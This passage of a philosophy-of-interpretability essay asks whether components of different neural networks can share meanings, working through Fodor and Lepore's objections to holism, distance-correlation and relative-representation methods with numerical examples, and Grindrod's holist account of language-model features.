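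Someone who holds that each part has exactly one correct label can't accept this reply, but someone who thinks a part's meaning depends on how the network is divided can. They can still read the parts one at a time once the division is fixed. So the existence of many workable decompositions is not in itself evidence for holism, the view that no division gives parts with separate meanings.

### Whether two networks can share a meaning

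Holists have a different difficulty, which is explaining how two systems could mean the same thing by anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this objection as it applies to people. If the meaning of each word depends on all of a person's beliefs, two people who differ in a single belief mean different things by every word. They cannot disagree, because neither is denying what the other asserts. No psychological law can cover both of them either, because they have no beliefs in common.

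The same argument applies to two models trained from different random starts, which differ in nearly every weight. If a component's meaning depends on the whole network, no component of one model means the same as any component of the other. What researchers learn about a deception feature in one version of a model then applies, strictly speaking, only to that version.

Holists usually answer that meanings can be similar without being identical, but it is hard to say what makes them similar. If two people both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, this shows that they mean similar things by "cat" only if they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which a holist has to deny. Likewise, the fact that two networks' "cat" features each excite an "animal" feature shows that the "cat" features are similar only if the "animal" features are already known to match.

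Some holists divide meaning into a wide part, which is what a word refers to, and a narrow part, which is its role in a person's thinking. Only the narrow part depends on the rest of the person's thinking, so two people can refer to the same animals even if they disagree about them. Similarly, curve detectors in two networks might respond to the same curves even if the networks use the detectors differently. Fodor and Lepore asked why a particular role must go with a particular reference, and why something could not play the role of "water" in a person's thinking while referring to the number four.

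Another reply is that a community fixes what its words mean, so one speaker's odd beliefs don't change those meanings. This may help with the words in a model's training text, which belong to a human language, but it helps less with the model's components, because no community has conventions for using them.

### Comparing distances between activations

The philosopher Paul Churchland made the appeal to similarity more exact by proposing that a concept is a position in the space of a network's activations, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. Fodor and Lepore replied that this compares concepts only within one space. Two networks have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same in both, and whether they do was the original question.

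Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, propose comparing networks without interpreting their dimensions. They give two networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations in each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. For $m$ inputs, each list has $m(m-1)/2$ entries.

| Input | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
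| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| B | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) |
| C | (0, 4) | (1, 1, 9) |

The distances A–B, A–C and B–C are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although the networks have different numbers of units and no coordinate of one obviously corresponds to a coordinate of the other.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted measurements of coloured samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the measurements in four ways and trained five networks on each code from different random starts. Among networks with the same code, the correlations were all above 0.87. Distances between inputs in one code, which used binary numbers, had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those in two of the other codes, but the hidden layers of networks trained on these three codes had correlations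 above 0.8. The networks therefore represented the colours more similarly than their inputs did. However, they had all learned the same five labels, so the experiment does not show how similar the representations would be in networks trained on different tasks.

Fodor and Lepore replied, in Grindrod's summary, that two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, so someone has to decide which space and which measure of distance capture their meaning. The choice of measure can change which points are nearest to each other. Among the points (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1), the first is nearest to the third by straight-line distance but nearest to the second by angle.

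Rescaling strengthens the reply for layers of ReLU units. Rescaling the first unit of the two-unit network by ten leaves the network's outputs the same but moves B to (30, 0). The three distances become 30, 4 and about 30.3, and their correlation with the other network's distances falls from 1 to about 0.01. Comparing distances is safer in the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, because the changes of axes allowed there don't alter distances.

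Neuroscientists use similar comparisons. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed the problem that the units of a computer model have no obvious counterparts among brain cells or the small volumes that a scanner measures. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that this kind of analysis can mislead researchers about mechanisms. For example, if every circle in a set of test pictures is red and every square is blue, the distances between pictures in a network that records only shape can correlate perfectly with those in a network that records only colour. Adding blue circles and red squares would reveal the difference.

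### Describing a point by shared examples

In 2022, Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced a related method called relative representations. Researchers give each network the same reference examples, then describe any other activation by its similarity to the network's activations for those examples. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors.

Suppose the references are a picture of a cat, with activation (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a bus, with activation (1, 0), and that a picture of a dog has activation (0, 1). The dog's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the cat and 0 with the bus, so its relative representation is (0.8, 0). If a second network has the same layer rotated by 90 degrees, the activations are (−0.8, 0.6) for the cat, (0, 1) for the bus and (−1, 0) for the dog. All three activations have changed, but the dog's relative representation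 is still (0.8, 0).

The method avoids the circle in the "cat" and "mammal" example because the two networks only have to share some pictures, without assuming that the pictures have the same meaning in both. It still has some of the weaknesses of comparing distances. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by ten would reduce the dog's cosine with the cat from 0.8 to about 0.13. The references also have to be varied enough, since a dog and a daisy might look alike if described only by their similarity to vehicles.

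This partly supports holism. Meanings that consist of relations can be compared across networks, contrary to what Fodor and Lepore argued. But if a short list of references is enough to identify a point, then its meaning, as far as this method captures it, depends on only a few of its relations, which is closer to molecularism.

### Features in different language models

In recent comparisons of language models, as in comparisons of dictionaries from a single model, regions of the space match more closely than individual features do. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues' finding that autoencoder features cover similar spaces even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that identified corresponding features in models with different architectures.

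This agreement is some evidence that features reflect more than the accidents of one training run. In Olah and colleagues' toy network, too, the useful weights matched between two runs and the interference weights did not. But features can also match for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same random values. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches another group found between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers probably depend on these shared starting values.

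A match between features in two models is a reason to try the old label in the new model, but the label still needs testing there. The matched features may respond to the same texts but have different effects, as the two features for "green" did within a single model.

### What words mean and what components mean

Grindrod defends holism using the same idea of comparing positions, but he applies it to the meanings of words in language models, not to the meanings of the models' components. A model represents words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. On his view, a word's meaning lies in its proximity to other words, so its exact location doesn't matter. Two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. He therefore answers the question of which space to use by saying that meaning is not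 defined within any one space, and that all of them represent it more or less well.

Autoencoder features seem to count against this view. If a model represents "king" by combining features for masculine, royal, leader and head of a family, the word's meaning might be made of these parts and not depend on "queen" or "prince". One argument for this is that an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up features, so the features must be what the activation is made of. Grindrod replies by imagining that someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild the words from a stock of them, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

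He also argues that the features researchers find do not look like basic meanings. A random sample from one Gemma 2 model includes features for roofing materials, air conditioning systems, legal citations and a keyword in computer code. Dictionaries with tens of millions of features have far more entries than a language has words, so they don't have to reduce meanings to a small basic set. He adds a puzzle from Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that other part should be a possible meaning without "coloured", but it is hard to see what it could be. It is also hard to say what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

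Grindrod concludes that features are further points in the same network of similarities as words, so a holist can accept that they exist. One difficulty he sees is that there is a third direction between any two, which would give the network infinitely many points. He answers that most directions in between mean nothing, and that we shouldn't expect a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for this pair, but some meanings do lie between others, as orange lies between red and yellow. The unstable features suggest that some regions of a real model may be more like the circle of hues, where a different training run produces features in directions that had none in the first.

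Even if Grindrod is right about words, components could still have meanings of their own. His test for sameness of meaning is easier to apply to words, because two models of English both have a point for "king" and researchers can look up its neighbours in each. Feature 347 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 347 in another, so researchers must first match the features, usually by comparing their directions or the texts that activate them.
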